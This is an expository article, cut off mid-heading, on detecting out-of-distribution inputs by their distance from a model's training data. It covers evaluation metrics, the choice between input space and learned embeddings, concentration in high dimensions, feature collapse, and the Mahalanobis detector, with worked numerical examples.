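# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by their distance from the training data

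## What the distance to the training data is meant to tell

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. Distance-based methods measure how far an input lies from the training data and flag it when it lies too far. Detection is needed because an ordinary classifier has no way to reject an input and distributes all its confidence among the classes it has. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. The classifier should reject the picture, but without an added detection method it will label the selfie as a type of food.

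The classifier's confidence can be misleading in such cases. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a small network trained on handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. They attributed this to the softmax, the function that turns a network's class scores into probabilities. The softmax uses exponentials, so a modest lead in the scores becomes near-certainty. Measuring the distance to the training data does not involve the softmax.

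Inputs from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). A neural network processes an input layer by layer, and the outputs of a layer's units are its *activations*. The vector of activations from one late layer is the network's *embedding* of the input. This is usually the layer just before the one that computes the class scores, and in that case the activations are also called penultimate or pre-logit features. A detector can measure distances between raw inputs, between embeddings, or between activations at several depths. In each case it can be *post-hoc*, meaning it can be added without retraining the network.

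### Two questions that are easy to run together

A doctor can use the distance to tell whether a patient is unlike the patients in the training data. This is a different question from whether to rely on the model's forecast for that patient, which is what she wants to know when she reads it.

Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting misclassified examples and detecting examples from another distribution as separate problems. A network that they trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, misclassified 20.7% of the test images. All the test images were in-distribution, so a perfect out-of-distribution detector would have flagged none of these errors. A model can also be right about out-of-distribution inputs. For example, if a hospital buys a new scanner that makes every image look slightly different, the model may well go on diagnosing correctly.

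If we conclude that a model is probably wrong about an input because the input is far from the training data, we assume that the model is dependable only where it had examples to learn from. That assumption is reasonable, but it sometimes fails. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a further problem with detectors that measure distance in an embedding. They measure how far an input's *features* are from those of the training data, and a network that learned only to tell cars from trucks may well give a dog the features of a truck, so the detector can miss it.

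### Kinds of shift

A data distribution is a joint distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y, and it can change in more than one way. In a *semantic shift*, the classes change, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives a picture of an airplane. In a *covariate shift*, the classes stay the same but the inputs look different, as when cartoons replace photographs or a camera adds noise.

How useful it is to flag an input depends on the kind of shift. Under semantic shift, every answer the classifier can give is wrong, so it should not answer. Under covariate shift, a right answer exists, and users normally want the model to find it. Yang and colleagues therefore treat semantic shift as the main target of OOD detection. They make exceptions for medical images and privacy-sensitive uses, where a model should answer only on data exactly like its training data, and for game-playing agents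 that were not designed to transfer to another environment. It is impossible to tell from the distance alone which kind of shift produced it.

Even "a class the model never trained on" needs a careful definition. For ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) counts an image as OOD only if it contains no object from any of the classes, not even in the background. A northern elephant seal qualifies because it does not belong to the ImageNet class *sea lion*. A Sumatran orangutan does not qualify, because the plain English class name *orangutan* covers it, even though the class also carries the Latin name of the Bornean species. A detector that accepts a picture of one has therefore made no mistake.

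Inputs that closely resemble the training data are called *near OOD*, such as elephant seals when the training data shows sea lions. Random noise is *far OOD* when the training data consists of photographs. Near OOD is generally harder to detect. In an early example, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a part-of-speech tagger (a program that labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on) on Wall Street Journal articles, then used its confidence to detect text from other sources. Their detection score, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.80 for tweets but only 0.61 for weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's. These texts differ from the training data mostly in style, but one would expect the same ordering for new classes.

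### Scores, thresholds and two metrics

A detector gives each input an *OOD score*, then flags the input if the score is above a threshold and accepts it otherwise. The distance itself can serve as the score, with higher values meaning "more likely OOD". Many papers, including that of Li and colleagues, negate the distance, so that higher values mean "more likely ID". The choice of sign makes no substantive difference, as long as the reader notices which one a paper uses.

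The scale in the tagging experiment is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input, which one can find by counting pairs. Suppose four ID inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 5, and three OOD inputs score 2.5, 4 and 6. That makes twelve pairs. The OOD input at 2.5 beats two ID inputs, the one at 4 beats three, the one at 6 beats all four. Nine wins out of twelve give an AUROC of 0.75. (A tie would count as half a win.)

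In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment, low confidence separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90. AUROC depends only on the ranking of inputs, so an input can get 91% confidence and still be detectable. Real digits mostly got higher confidence than the noise.

*FPR95* is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of the ID inputs pass; lower is better. With 20 ID inputs, the threshold is just high enough to admit 19. If 3 out of 10 OOD inputs also score at or below it, FPR95 is 30%. The name can be confusing because ID is the positive class, so a "false positive" is an OOD input that the detector wrongly accepted, not a false alarm. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) both define the measure this way.

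A detector can have a high AUROC and a poor FPR95. If 20 ID inputs score 1 through 20 and 10 OOD inputs all score 18.5, each OOD input outranks 18 of the 20 ID inputs, so the AUROC is 0.90. But a threshold that accepts 19 of the ID inputs must be set at 19, which also accepts every OOD input, so FPR95 is 100%. Neither metric depends on how often OOD inputs occur in practice, and neither measures whether the model's predictions on the accepted inputs are right.

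### Density and local fit

Biomedical researchers have addressed the doctor's question more directly by studying *pointwise reliability*, the degree of trust that a single prediction for a new case deserves. *Trust me if you can*, a review of models that predict how cancers respond to drugs, explains why such a measure is useful. Once a model is in use, the true outcome is usually still unknown, so nobody can compute the model's error for a new patient.

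Much of this work rests on two principles, which *Can You Trust This Prediction?* (Schulam and Saria, 2019) traces back to a 1992 paper by Leonard and co-workers. The *density* principle is that a prediction is reliable if the training data contain examples similar to the new input. The *local fit* principle is that a prediction is reliable if the model made only small errors on those similar examples. *Tutorial* (Saria and Subbaswamy, 2019) proposes using both together to audit a model's individual predictions after training. Plain distance-based OOD detection uses only the density principle. Local fit also requires the true labels of the neighbouring examples and the model's predictions on them.

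In *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction*, Nicora, Rios and colleagues (2022) tested a combination of a density check and a local fit check on intensive-care patients. A prediction has to pass both. The density check compares each of a patient's attributes with the borders found in training and computes 1 − m_x/m, where m is the number of attributes and m_x is the number whose values fall outside those borders. The local fit check tests whether the model's accuracy on the nearest training examples exceeds a set level.

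To create a shift, they trained a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on male patients only and had it predict death in hospital for 3,166 test patients, about 72% of them women. The forest performed poorly, missing 447 of 478 deaths. All of its 477 errors fell among the 1,742 predictions that the combined check had marked unreliable, and none among the 1,424 marked reliable. But 1,265 of the flagged predictions, nearly three in four, were correct. The lack of errors among the predictions marked reliable also looks less surprising given that only 8 of those patients died.

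The same experiment gives a much worse result as a test of OOD detection. Women were the OOD group, yet the check passed 44% of them as reliable, compared with 47% of the men. It caught every error but barely distinguished the two groups, which shows that detecting errors and detecting OOD inputs are separate problems.

The later *Benchmarking Methods for Pointwise Reliability* (Correia, Paredes and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result, using 4,412 patient records from an Indonesian hospital and a simple model that chose between in-patient and out-patient care with 73% accuracy. One method counted the training examples of the predicted class within a fixed distance. For out-patients, the error rate was about as high in the top tenth of that reliability scale as in the bottom tenth. A second method multiplied three quantities: the density of nearby examples, the share of those neighbours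 whose true label matched the prediction, and the share for which the model gave the same answer. With this product, errors became rare at the top of the scale, and its advantage held over ten random splits of the data, though random splits introduce no deliberate shift. Local fit helped here mainly by showing where the two classes overlap, which the count of neighbours alone did not show.

Newer tools apply both principles with trained models. *RelAI* (Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) uses autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their own input, to check for shift from the training data, and a second model to estimate how well the predictor performs near a given input. Among predictions of multiple sclerosis patients' outcomes, those the tool classed as reliable were more accurate.

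Both principles lean on the word "similar", and neither defines it. Schulam and Saria warn that Euclidean distance often ignores how the model itself represents its inputs: two inputs can lie far apart in the raw data and close together inside the network. Their own method estimates how much a prediction would vary if the model had learned from other samples of the same data. For large training sets the variance comes to approximately

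σ²(x) ≈ Σᵢ rᵢ² k(x, xᵢ),

where rᵢ is the model's error on training example xᵢ and k is a measure of similarity derived from the model. Large errors on similar examples raise the sum, which is local fit. Density comes in through k, which gives more weight to directions in which the training data leave the model's parameters loosely determined.

### A small example

A two-dimensional example shows how much depends on the meaning of "similar". An embedding has two classes, with class 1 centred at (0, 0) and class 2 at (6, 0). Both have a standard deviation of 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second, so each forms a wide, flat cloud. The classifier assigns two new inputs, P and Q, to class 1.

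| Point | Coordinates | Distance to centre of class 1 | Distance to centre of class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2.5, 0) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Q | (0, 2) | 2.0 | 6.3 |

If the OOD score is the Euclidean distance to the nearest centre, P scores 2.5 and Q scores 2, so a threshold of 2.2 would flag P and accept Q. But P lies along the wide direction of its cloud, towards class 2, while Q lies along the narrow direction, far from class 2. Which of them should be flagged depends on what the score is meant to detect.

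What the distance tells depends on decisions that anyone building a detector has to make, roughly in this order. The builder first chooses whether to measure distance in the space of raw inputs or in a learned embedding. The next choice is the distance itself, which may run to the centre of a class or to the nearest training examples, and may or may not take the other classes into account. In a deep network, the builder also has to pick one or more layers. The geometry of the chosen space then needs checking, because every distance formula rests on an assumption about how the data are spread, which may not hold in an embedding. Setting a threshold makes sense only after this check, and the whole detector then needs testing on inputs like those it will receive in use.

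## Choosing the space: raw inputs or learned embeddings

The most direct approach is to measure distance between raw inputs. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, stores each picture as 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each picture is a point in 3,072 dimensions. A detector that uses these raw values doesn't need a neural network, which might discard the feature that makes an input unusual. But in many dimensions, the distances between points tend to become nearly equal, and the distance between two pictures' pixel values often doesn't match how similar they look to a person.

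### Why distances become alike

Take two points x and y whose d coordinates are all independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The difference in one coordinate, xᵢ − yᵢ, is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Its square has mean 2 and variance 8, because the square of a centred normal variable with variance v has variance 2v². Summing over d independent coordinates gives a squared distance with

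mean 2d, standard deviation √(8d), and relative spread √(8d) / 2d = √(2/d).

For d = 2, the relative spread of the squared distance is 1, so some pairs of points are much closer together than others. For a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 values, the relative spread is about 0.026. The unsquared distance between two random points in that space is about 78.4, give or take 1.

Suppose a new input is ordinary except that one coordinate has shifted by ten standard deviations. The shift adds 100 to the expected squared distance from any training point. In two dimensions, where that squared distance is normally 4 ± 4, the change is obvious. In 3,072 dimensions, the normal value is 6,144 ± 157, so an extra 100 is within the usual variation. But a shift of only half a standard deviation in *every* coordinate adds 768, almost five times the spread. High-dimensional distance can therefore reveal small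 changes across all coordinates but miss a huge change in one. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) concludes that concentration alone is not enough to tell whether distances are informative, and that in noisy data, neighbours may still be the right ones even when noise dominates the distances.

The effect does not require normally distributed data. The classic treatment, *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* by Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), divides the distance (or some fixed power of it) by its mean and looks at the variance of the result. If that variance goes to zero as the number of dimensions grows, the farthest of a fixed number of data points ends up hardly farther away than the nearest. In the example above the variance is 2/d, so the condition holds. It also holds for some data whose coordinates depend on one another. In the paper's experiments, the contrast between near and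 far could fade with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports the same decay for normal, uniform, heavy-tailed and sparse data after standardisation.

There are exceptions, and real data often fall under them. If all coordinates of each point are equal, the data lie on a diagonal line, and the problem stays one-dimensional however many coordinates are added. Distances also remain useful when the data form tight groups and the new point falls inside one of them. That group is then clearly closer than the rest, although the single nearest point within it means little. This suits OOD detection, since an ID input has a group close by and an OOD input may not.

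Photographs resemble the line more than the cloud of independent coordinates, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated in how many directions image data really vary. In m dimensions, the number of points within a radius r grows like rᵐ, so the spacing of a point's neighbours carries information about m. With T_j(x) for the distance from x to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at x is

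m̂ₖ(x) = [ (1/(k−1)) Σⱼ log( Tₖ(x) / T_j(x) ) ]⁻¹, with j running from 1 to k−1.

This is the *local intrinsic dimensionality* at x. They estimated the dimensionality of a whole dataset by averaging the inverses of the local estimates and inverting the result. To check the method, they used an image generator to make pictures of dogs, letting only ten of its input numbers vary, and the estimates settled around ten. For real datasets, the estimates were 7 to 13 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on the number of neighbours k.

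Putting d = 26 into √(2/d) gives 0.28, about eleven times the spread for 3,072 independent coordinates. This is only a rough guide, since images are not normally distributed in a flat space and the dimension estimates are uncertain. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) gives values from about 16 to 34 for the CIFAR-10 class *bird*, depending on the estimator. Even the highest of these is a tiny fraction of 3,072, so concentration is a smaller obstacle for images than the pixel count suggests. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) reports that classifiers based on the nearest training examples remain reasonably accurate on high-dimensional data, whereas full concentration would have reduced them to guessing. Low intrinsic dimension would also explain this result.

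### What pixel distance gets wrong

A more serious problem is that the distance between raw pixels can fail to match what the pictures show. If a row of pixels alternates between black and white (0, 1, 0, 1 and so on), shifting the pattern by one pixel changes every value by 1, while replacing the row with flat grey changes every value by only 0.5. By Euclidean distance, the grey row is therefore half as far from the original as the shifted stripes are.

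Darkening an image has a similar effect. Lowering every value in a CIFAR image by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the image by 0.2 × √3072 ≈ 11.1. A new object that changes a patch of 10 × 10 pixels by 0.5 in each colour moves it by 0.5 × √300 ≈ 8.7. A pixel-based detector would therefore react more strongly to the darkening, which is a harmless covariate shift, than to the new object, which may be a semantic one.

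*Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) describes a test in which viewers chose which of two distorted images looked more like a reference, before and after the distorted images were shifted by one pixel. Small shifts made little difference to the viewers' choices but affected existing similarity measures.

*Note 02*, a set of lecture notes on image classification, shows how much this spoils matching. It pairs ten CIFAR-10 test images with the closest of the 50,000 training images by pixel difference. Only about three of the ten matches belonged to the same class as the test image, compared with the one in ten expected by chance from ten classes. The closest match to a horse's head was a red car.

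*Minimum-Distortion Embedding* (2021) describes Euclidean distance between images as a poor global measure but an adequate local one. Two images with very close pixel values are surely similar, but two that are far apart may still be a picture and its rotated copy. A detector could therefore rely on very small pixel distances, but few new photographs have a training image that close, and for the rest the distance is not very informative. Other measures can fix individual faults. For instance, Pearson's correlation coefficient ignores changes of scale and offset, as *Monge's Optimal Transport Distance for Image Classification* (2016) points out, so uniform darkening leaves it unchanged, but it doesn't help with the shifted stripes. Someone has to think of each such fix in advance, and a photograph can change harmlessly in many ways.

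### Where input distance works well

These objections are much weaker when the inputs are a few measured quantities, each with a clear meaning. A ten-degree difference in temperature is the same size anywhere on the scale, and these inputs have no equivalent of a one-pixel shift, which can put two nearly identical images far apart.

Chemists use input distance in this way. They predict a molecule's properties, such as its toxicity, from numerical descriptors like its weight or how readily it dissolves in fat. They give each model an *applicability domain*, the region of descriptor space where they trust its predictions. The simplest domain is a box that runs from the lowest to the highest training value of each descriptor, similar to the check on attribute borders that Nicora and colleagues applied to intensive-care patients. This check misses unusual combinations of values that are each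 within range. For example, the training data may include patients who are 190 cm tall and patients who weigh 45 kg, but no patient with both measurements. Measuring the distance to the nearest training example, after sensibly rescaling the features, catches such cases.

Rescaling is where most of the judgement goes. Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma proposed a careful version for environmental maps in *Predicting into unknown space?* (2021). A typical model there learns from field sites where somebody has measured, say, the carbon in the soil, and then predicts it for a whole continent from climate and terrain. Their *dissimilarity index* standardises each predictor by its mean and standard deviation in the training data, and multiplies it by a weight wⱼ for its importance in the model. With z for the standardised values, the distance from a new location x to training site i is

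d(x, xᵢ) = √( Σⱼ wⱼ² (zⱼ − zᵢⱼ)² ),

and the index divides the smallest such distance by the mean distance d̄ between training sites:

DI(x) = minᵢ d(x, xᵢ) / d̄.

An index of 0 means that the location has the same predictor values as some training site. Suppose temperature has weight 1 and rainfall 0.25, and a location differs from its nearest site by one standard deviation in temperature and four in rainfall. Each weighted difference is 1, so the distance is √2 ≈ 1.41. If training sites are 2 apart on average, the index is 1.41/2 ≈ 0.71. The *area of applicability* is the set of locations whose index is below a limit. Meyer and Pebesma derive this limit from how far training sites are from those in other cross-validation folds (the groups held out in turn to test a model).

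The weights partly address Schulam and Saria's criticism that Euclidean distance ignores how the model represents its inputs, but they also introduce a risk. If the model made no use of rainfall because rainfall hardly varied across the training sites, rainfall's weight will be close to zero, and the index will barely increase for a desert site. A learned embedding takes the same idea much further by stretching the differences that mattered in training and shrinking the others, so it carries the same risk.

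### What a trained classifier keeps

A network trained on labelled examples tends to retain information that separates its classes into the late layers, and training does not reward it for preserving the rest. Losing the rest is often useful. If the training data shows cats in both bright and dim light, brightness does not help to recognise a cat, and a network that ignores it avoids the problem of the darkened image.

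The small example from the previous section shows how a learned embedding can hide an unusual input. The two clouds have the same shape, so the best boundary between them is the vertical line halfway between their centres, and only the first coordinate matters for classification. Suppose a further layer of the network keeps that coordinate and drops the other. The classifier loses no accuracy. P, at (2.5, 0), stays 2.5 away from the centre. But Q, at (0, 2), was four standard deviations from its centre in the narrow direction and now lands exactly on it, so no distance in the new space can flag Q.

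This mapping of OOD inputs onto the region that ID inputs occupy is called *feature collapse*. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) illustrated it in two dimensions. They trained a network to separate two round clouds of points, then fed it a grid of unrelated points. The network mapped the plane onto a single line, and a starred point that was far from both classes in the input space landed on top of class data.

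Van Amersfoort and colleagues also measured how this collapse affects detection, using two methods that place a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, on top of a network's features. The ID data were CIFAR-10 and the OOD data were SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. One method classified 93.6% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, but its AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.498, which is chance. The other method's AUROC was 0.876. Both reached about 0.96 with a network constrained to roughly preserve distances. The comparison also changed the architecture, so the constraint may not account for all of the improvement. The figures don't carry over directly to ordinary classifiers either, because the researchers trace the collapse to a term in these methods' training objective that rewards it. Still, the first method's result shows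 that a network can classify its own classes accurately even when its features are of no use for detecting an OOD dataset.

*Neural collapse* has a similar name to feature collapse, but it concerns the embeddings of training examples rather than where the network maps OOD inputs. Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described it in 2020, having observed it in image classifiers that they kept training after the training error had reached zero. The members of each class converged on their class centre, so that within-class scatter became tiny compared with between-class scatter, and the centres spread out until they were all the same distance from one another.

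Neural collapse can help a detector or harm it. If training shrank the clouds of the small example to a tenth of their width and left P where it is, P would go from 1.25 standard deviations from its centre to 12.5. But the layers that draw in the members of class 1 may draw in P too. The shrinkage also removes directions. The centres of C classes span at most C − 1 dimensions, so with two classes everything ends up near a line, and Q's unusual second coordinate is lost. Tight, well-separated training clusters in a classifier's own features are therefore not evidence that a distance-based detector will work, because they describe only the training data.

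A classifier's own features require no extra computation, because the network already produces them, and they reflect what the classifier responds to. To avoid their defects, one can either train the network so that its distances are more informative or use an embedding from another model.

### Training that shapes the distances

*Supervised contrastive* training, which Prannay Khosla and colleagues introduced in 2020, works on distances directly. It scales every embedding z to length 1, so that all inputs lie on a sphere, and for each example i in a batch it minimises

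Lᵢ = −(1/|S(i)|) Σ log [ exp(zᵢ·zₛ/τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/τ) ].

The outer sum runs over the set S(i) of other examples with the same label as example i, the inner sum runs over all other examples in the batch, and τ is a constant that controls how much the closest examples dominate. The loss falls when examples of the same class move together and examples of different classes move apart.

CIDER, a method by Yifei Ming and colleagues, replaces most of these pairwise comparisons with a *prototype* for each class, a learned point on the sphere. Training pulls each example towards its class's prototype and pushes the prototypes apart. A single prototype summarizes a varied class only crudely, so a successor called PALM gives each class several.

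In *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a fault in giving every class the same number of prototypes. They trained PALM on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 with six prototypes each, and about 9% of the prototypes nearly coincided with one from another class, for example between leopard and tiger or between rose and tulip. Their method, APEX, chooses the number separately for each class. Before training, it extracts features with DINOv2, a large pretrained image model, fits mixtures of normal distributions to each class, and picks the number of distributions that best balances fit against the number of parameters. At test time, it computes a distance to each class centre and shortens it for classes whose prototypes are compact and well separated.

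The table gives their averages for CIFAR-100. The far-OOD data were five collections of house numbers, textures and scenes. kNN+ uses supervised contrastive training and scores each input by its distance to nearby training examples.

| Method | FPR95, far OOD | AUROC, far OOD | AUROC, near OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN+ | 60.2% | 0.861 | 0.790 |
| CIDER | 47.0% | 0.872 | 0.772 |
| PALM | 33.4% | 0.925 | 0.798 |
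| APEX | 29.3% | 0.929 | 0.810 |

Using several prototypes per class instead of one greatly improved far-OOD detection, while adapting the number to each class added much less. Peng and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points for APEX's FPR95 and about half a point for its AUROC, so its lead over PALM looks solid on FPR95 but doubtful on AUROC. Shuffling the numbers among the classes raised FPR95 from 30.1% to 30.8%, which is within the noise. This is weak evidence for their claim that matching the right number to the right class is essential.

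For near OOD, the scores in the table differ by at most 0.04, and CIDER does worse than kNN+. Even APEX had an average FPR95 of 63%. Shaping the distances between known classes evidently does not guarantee that a similar but unknown class will be separated from them. CIFAR-100 may be too small for a network to learn the features needed to separate it.

### Embeddings from a pretrained model

A model pretrained on a much larger and more varied collection is more likely to have learned such features. It can provide the embedding, while the task's training data only define what counts as in-distribution.

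In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested how well learned embeddings can be used to detect out-of-distribution inputs without labels or further training of the model. They took embeddings from frozen image and language models in 59 combinations of model and task and applied two very different detectors. One fits a single normal distribution to all in-distribution embeddings and scores inputs by Mahalanobis distance, which divides the distance in each direction by how much the training data vary along it. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model (a network that learns to remove noise from data) on the embeddings and tests whether the area immediately around an input's embedding looks typical.

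With DINOv3, a family of image models trained without labels, the Mahalanobis detector gave these AUROCs for three model sizes:

| ID data and OOD data | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| ImageNet-200 and SSB-hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| ImageNet-200 and NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |

ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet, SSB-hard is a set of closely related classes, and NINCO is a collection Bitterwolf and colleagues assembled under their strict definition of OOD. Detection improves markedly with model size on the three near-OOD tests but gets slightly worse on the easy test against house numbers.

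Moving from the small model to the large one also narrowed the gap between the two detectors' average AUROCs on the ImageNet-200 tests, from 0.093 to 0.005. Barkley and colleagues take this to mean that the embedding matters more than the detector once the embedding is good enough. Their comparison with earlier work also suggests that the embedding matters. SCOPED, the predecessor of ReSCOPED, applies a similar test to the images themselves and scored 0.477 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, slightly below chance. ReSCOPED scored 0.969 in the embedding of the large DINOv3 model.

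Results for language were less uniform. On CLINC150, a set of user requests whose OOD examples have intents absent from the training data, Mahalanobis distance in Qwen3 embeddings scored 0.856 with the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.903 with the 4-billion-parameter one. On SST, which sets film reviews against text from other sources, the largest Qwen3 model reached 0.951, but the much older and smaller BERT reached 0.965. Results from two detectors are also weak evidence that the choice of detector hardly matters, and Barkley and colleagues call for tests with other families of detectors and harder shifts.

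The study measures how well distance separates datasets, but not whether it identifies a classifier's mistakes. Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025) examined both in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*. They used six classifiers trained on ImageNet and a separate embedding model, and accepted a classifier's prediction only if enough ImageNet training images lay within a set distance of the new image in the embedding. The test images came from ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set with the same classes, and from about 10,000 ObjectNet images whose classes also appear in ImageNet. They tuned the detector on three quarters of ImageNet-V2 and kept the rest for testing.

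To measure the benefit, they plotted the classifier's accuracy against the share of images accepted and computed the gain, which is the fraction of the possible improvement over unfiltered accuracy that the filter achieved. They also computed the usual AUROC, with ImageNet as ID and the other two sets as OOD. The following figures are for their best embedding, a version of DINOv2, and the gain is for the classifier DeiT-Base.

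| Test images | AUROC as OOD detector | Accuracy without filter | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.587 | 70% | 0.45 ± 0.08 |
| ObjectNet | 0.851 | 27% | 0.21 ± 0.15 |

The distance barely separated ImageNet-V2 images from ImageNet images, but it didn't need to, since the two datasets have the same classes and similar pictures. It was still quite good at identifying the images that the classifier got right. On ObjectNet, the distance separated the datasets well but was much less useful for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and the spread of ± 0.15 makes it unclear how much, if at all, it helped.

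Standard detectors that used a classifier's own features or class scores did about as well as the separate embedding on ImageNet-V2, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.62. On ObjectNet, those that used ResNet-101 did better than the separate embedding, reaching 0.89 to 0.90. Kazanskii and Kasianov caution that this comparison changes both the embedding and the detection method, so it cannot show which made the difference.

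The embedding model's training data seems to have mattered more than the size of its output. MobileNet-V2, trained only on ImageNet, has more output dimensions than DINOv2 (1,000 versus 768), but on ImageNet-V2 it achieved only 0.19 of the possible gain for DeiT-Base. Kazanskii and Kasianov attribute DINOv2's better performance to its 142 million varied training images, though the two models also differ in architecture and training method.

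A separate embedding gives the same distances for an image whichever classifier makes the prediction, and no amount of pretraining can fix this. The six classifiers' accuracy on the ImageNet-V2 test images ranged from 54% to 70%, so one classifier recognised many images that another did not. For those images, the distance from the training data can't be used to tell which classifier is right.

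## Distance to the centre of each class

A detector needs a rule that turns an input's position in the embedding into a score. The simplest is the Euclidean distance to the nearest class centre. In the small example, this rule gives P the higher score, although P is only 1.25 standard deviations from its centre and Q is four. The *Mahalanobis distance* corrects this by accounting for the spread of the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) turned it into a post-hoc detector for neural networks in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Later work still uses this detector as a baseline.

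### The procedure

The detector needs a trained classifier and its labelled training examples. In its basic form it uses the penultimate features, written z here.

1. Run every training example through the network and record its embedding.
2. For each class k, average the embeddings of its examples. The result is the class centre μ_k.
3. Subtract from each embedding the centre of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all these differences together. This is the average of (zᵢ − μ)(zᵢ − μ)ᵀ over the training examples, where μ is the centre of example i's own class.
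4. For a new input with embedding z, compute the squared distance to every centre, M_k(z) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k).
5. Take the smallest of these distances as the OOD score.

Lee and colleagues negate this score. They trained a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and tested the score on it, using house numbers from SVHN as OOD data. The score had an AUROC of 0.939 and an FPR95 of 45%, compared with 0.899 and 68% for softmax confidence.

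ODIN, an older method, did better than this basic version, with an AUROC of 0.967. It softens the softmax and changes each pixel slightly to raise the network's confidence before scoring the image. Lee and colleagues similarly changed the pixels to reduce the Mahalanobis distance, then measured the distance again. This raised their AUROC to 0.983, and combining the scores of several layers raised it to 0.991. The method's reputation for beating ODIN therefore depends partly on these additions.

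### What the formula assumes

The procedure assumes that the embeddings of each class follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. Under these assumptions, the log density of class k at z is −½M_k(z) plus a constant that is the same for every class. The class whose centre is nearest in Mahalanobis distance is therefore the class under which the embedding has the highest density.

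Lee and colleagues justified the assumptions by a link to the softmax. If class k makes up a share β_k of the data, the probability of class k given z is proportional to β_k exp(−½M_k(z)). Multiplying out the distance gives

M_k(z) = zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹μ_k.

The first term does not depend on the class, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. This leaves a softmax over scores that are linear in z, which is what the last layer of an ordinary classifier computes. Lee and colleagues concluded from this that the embeddings of a trained classifier might follow such Gaussians. Other distributions also lead to linear scores, so the match does not establish that the embeddings are Gaussian. They also found that assigning each test image to its nearest centre was about as accurate as using the softmax. The centres and Σ are therefore enough to tell the classes apart, but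 this is only weak evidence that the classes are Gaussian.

The term that cancels matters for detection. In the small example, with equally common classes, the formula gives P a 68% probability of belonging to class 1 and Q a 99% probability. The second coordinate, which makes Q unusual, adds the same amount to both distances, so it changes the distances but not these probabilities.

The assumption of equal covariance is partly a practical necessity. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and a ResNet embedding may have 512 dimensions. A covariance matrix estimated from 500 points in 512 dimensions has no inverse, so using a separate matrix for each class would require further adjustment. Pooling the classes solves this, but it distorts distances when the classes have different covariances. Suppose that along the first axis class 1 had a true variance of 7 and class 2 a true variance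 of 1. The pooled variance would still be 4. A point at (10, 0) would lie four of class 2's own standard deviations from its centre, yet its squared distance would be only 16/4 = 4, which is unremarkable. The detector would also flag too many members of class 1.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, argued that a neural network's embeddings are unlikely to have the same covariance in every class. The last layer compares an embedding with each class by an inner product, which depends largely on the angle between vectors, so the classes tend to stretch outwards from the origin in different directions. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested the assumptions of equal covariance and Gaussian classes directly and found that some ImageNet models violate both.

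### Whitening and the two kinds of scatter

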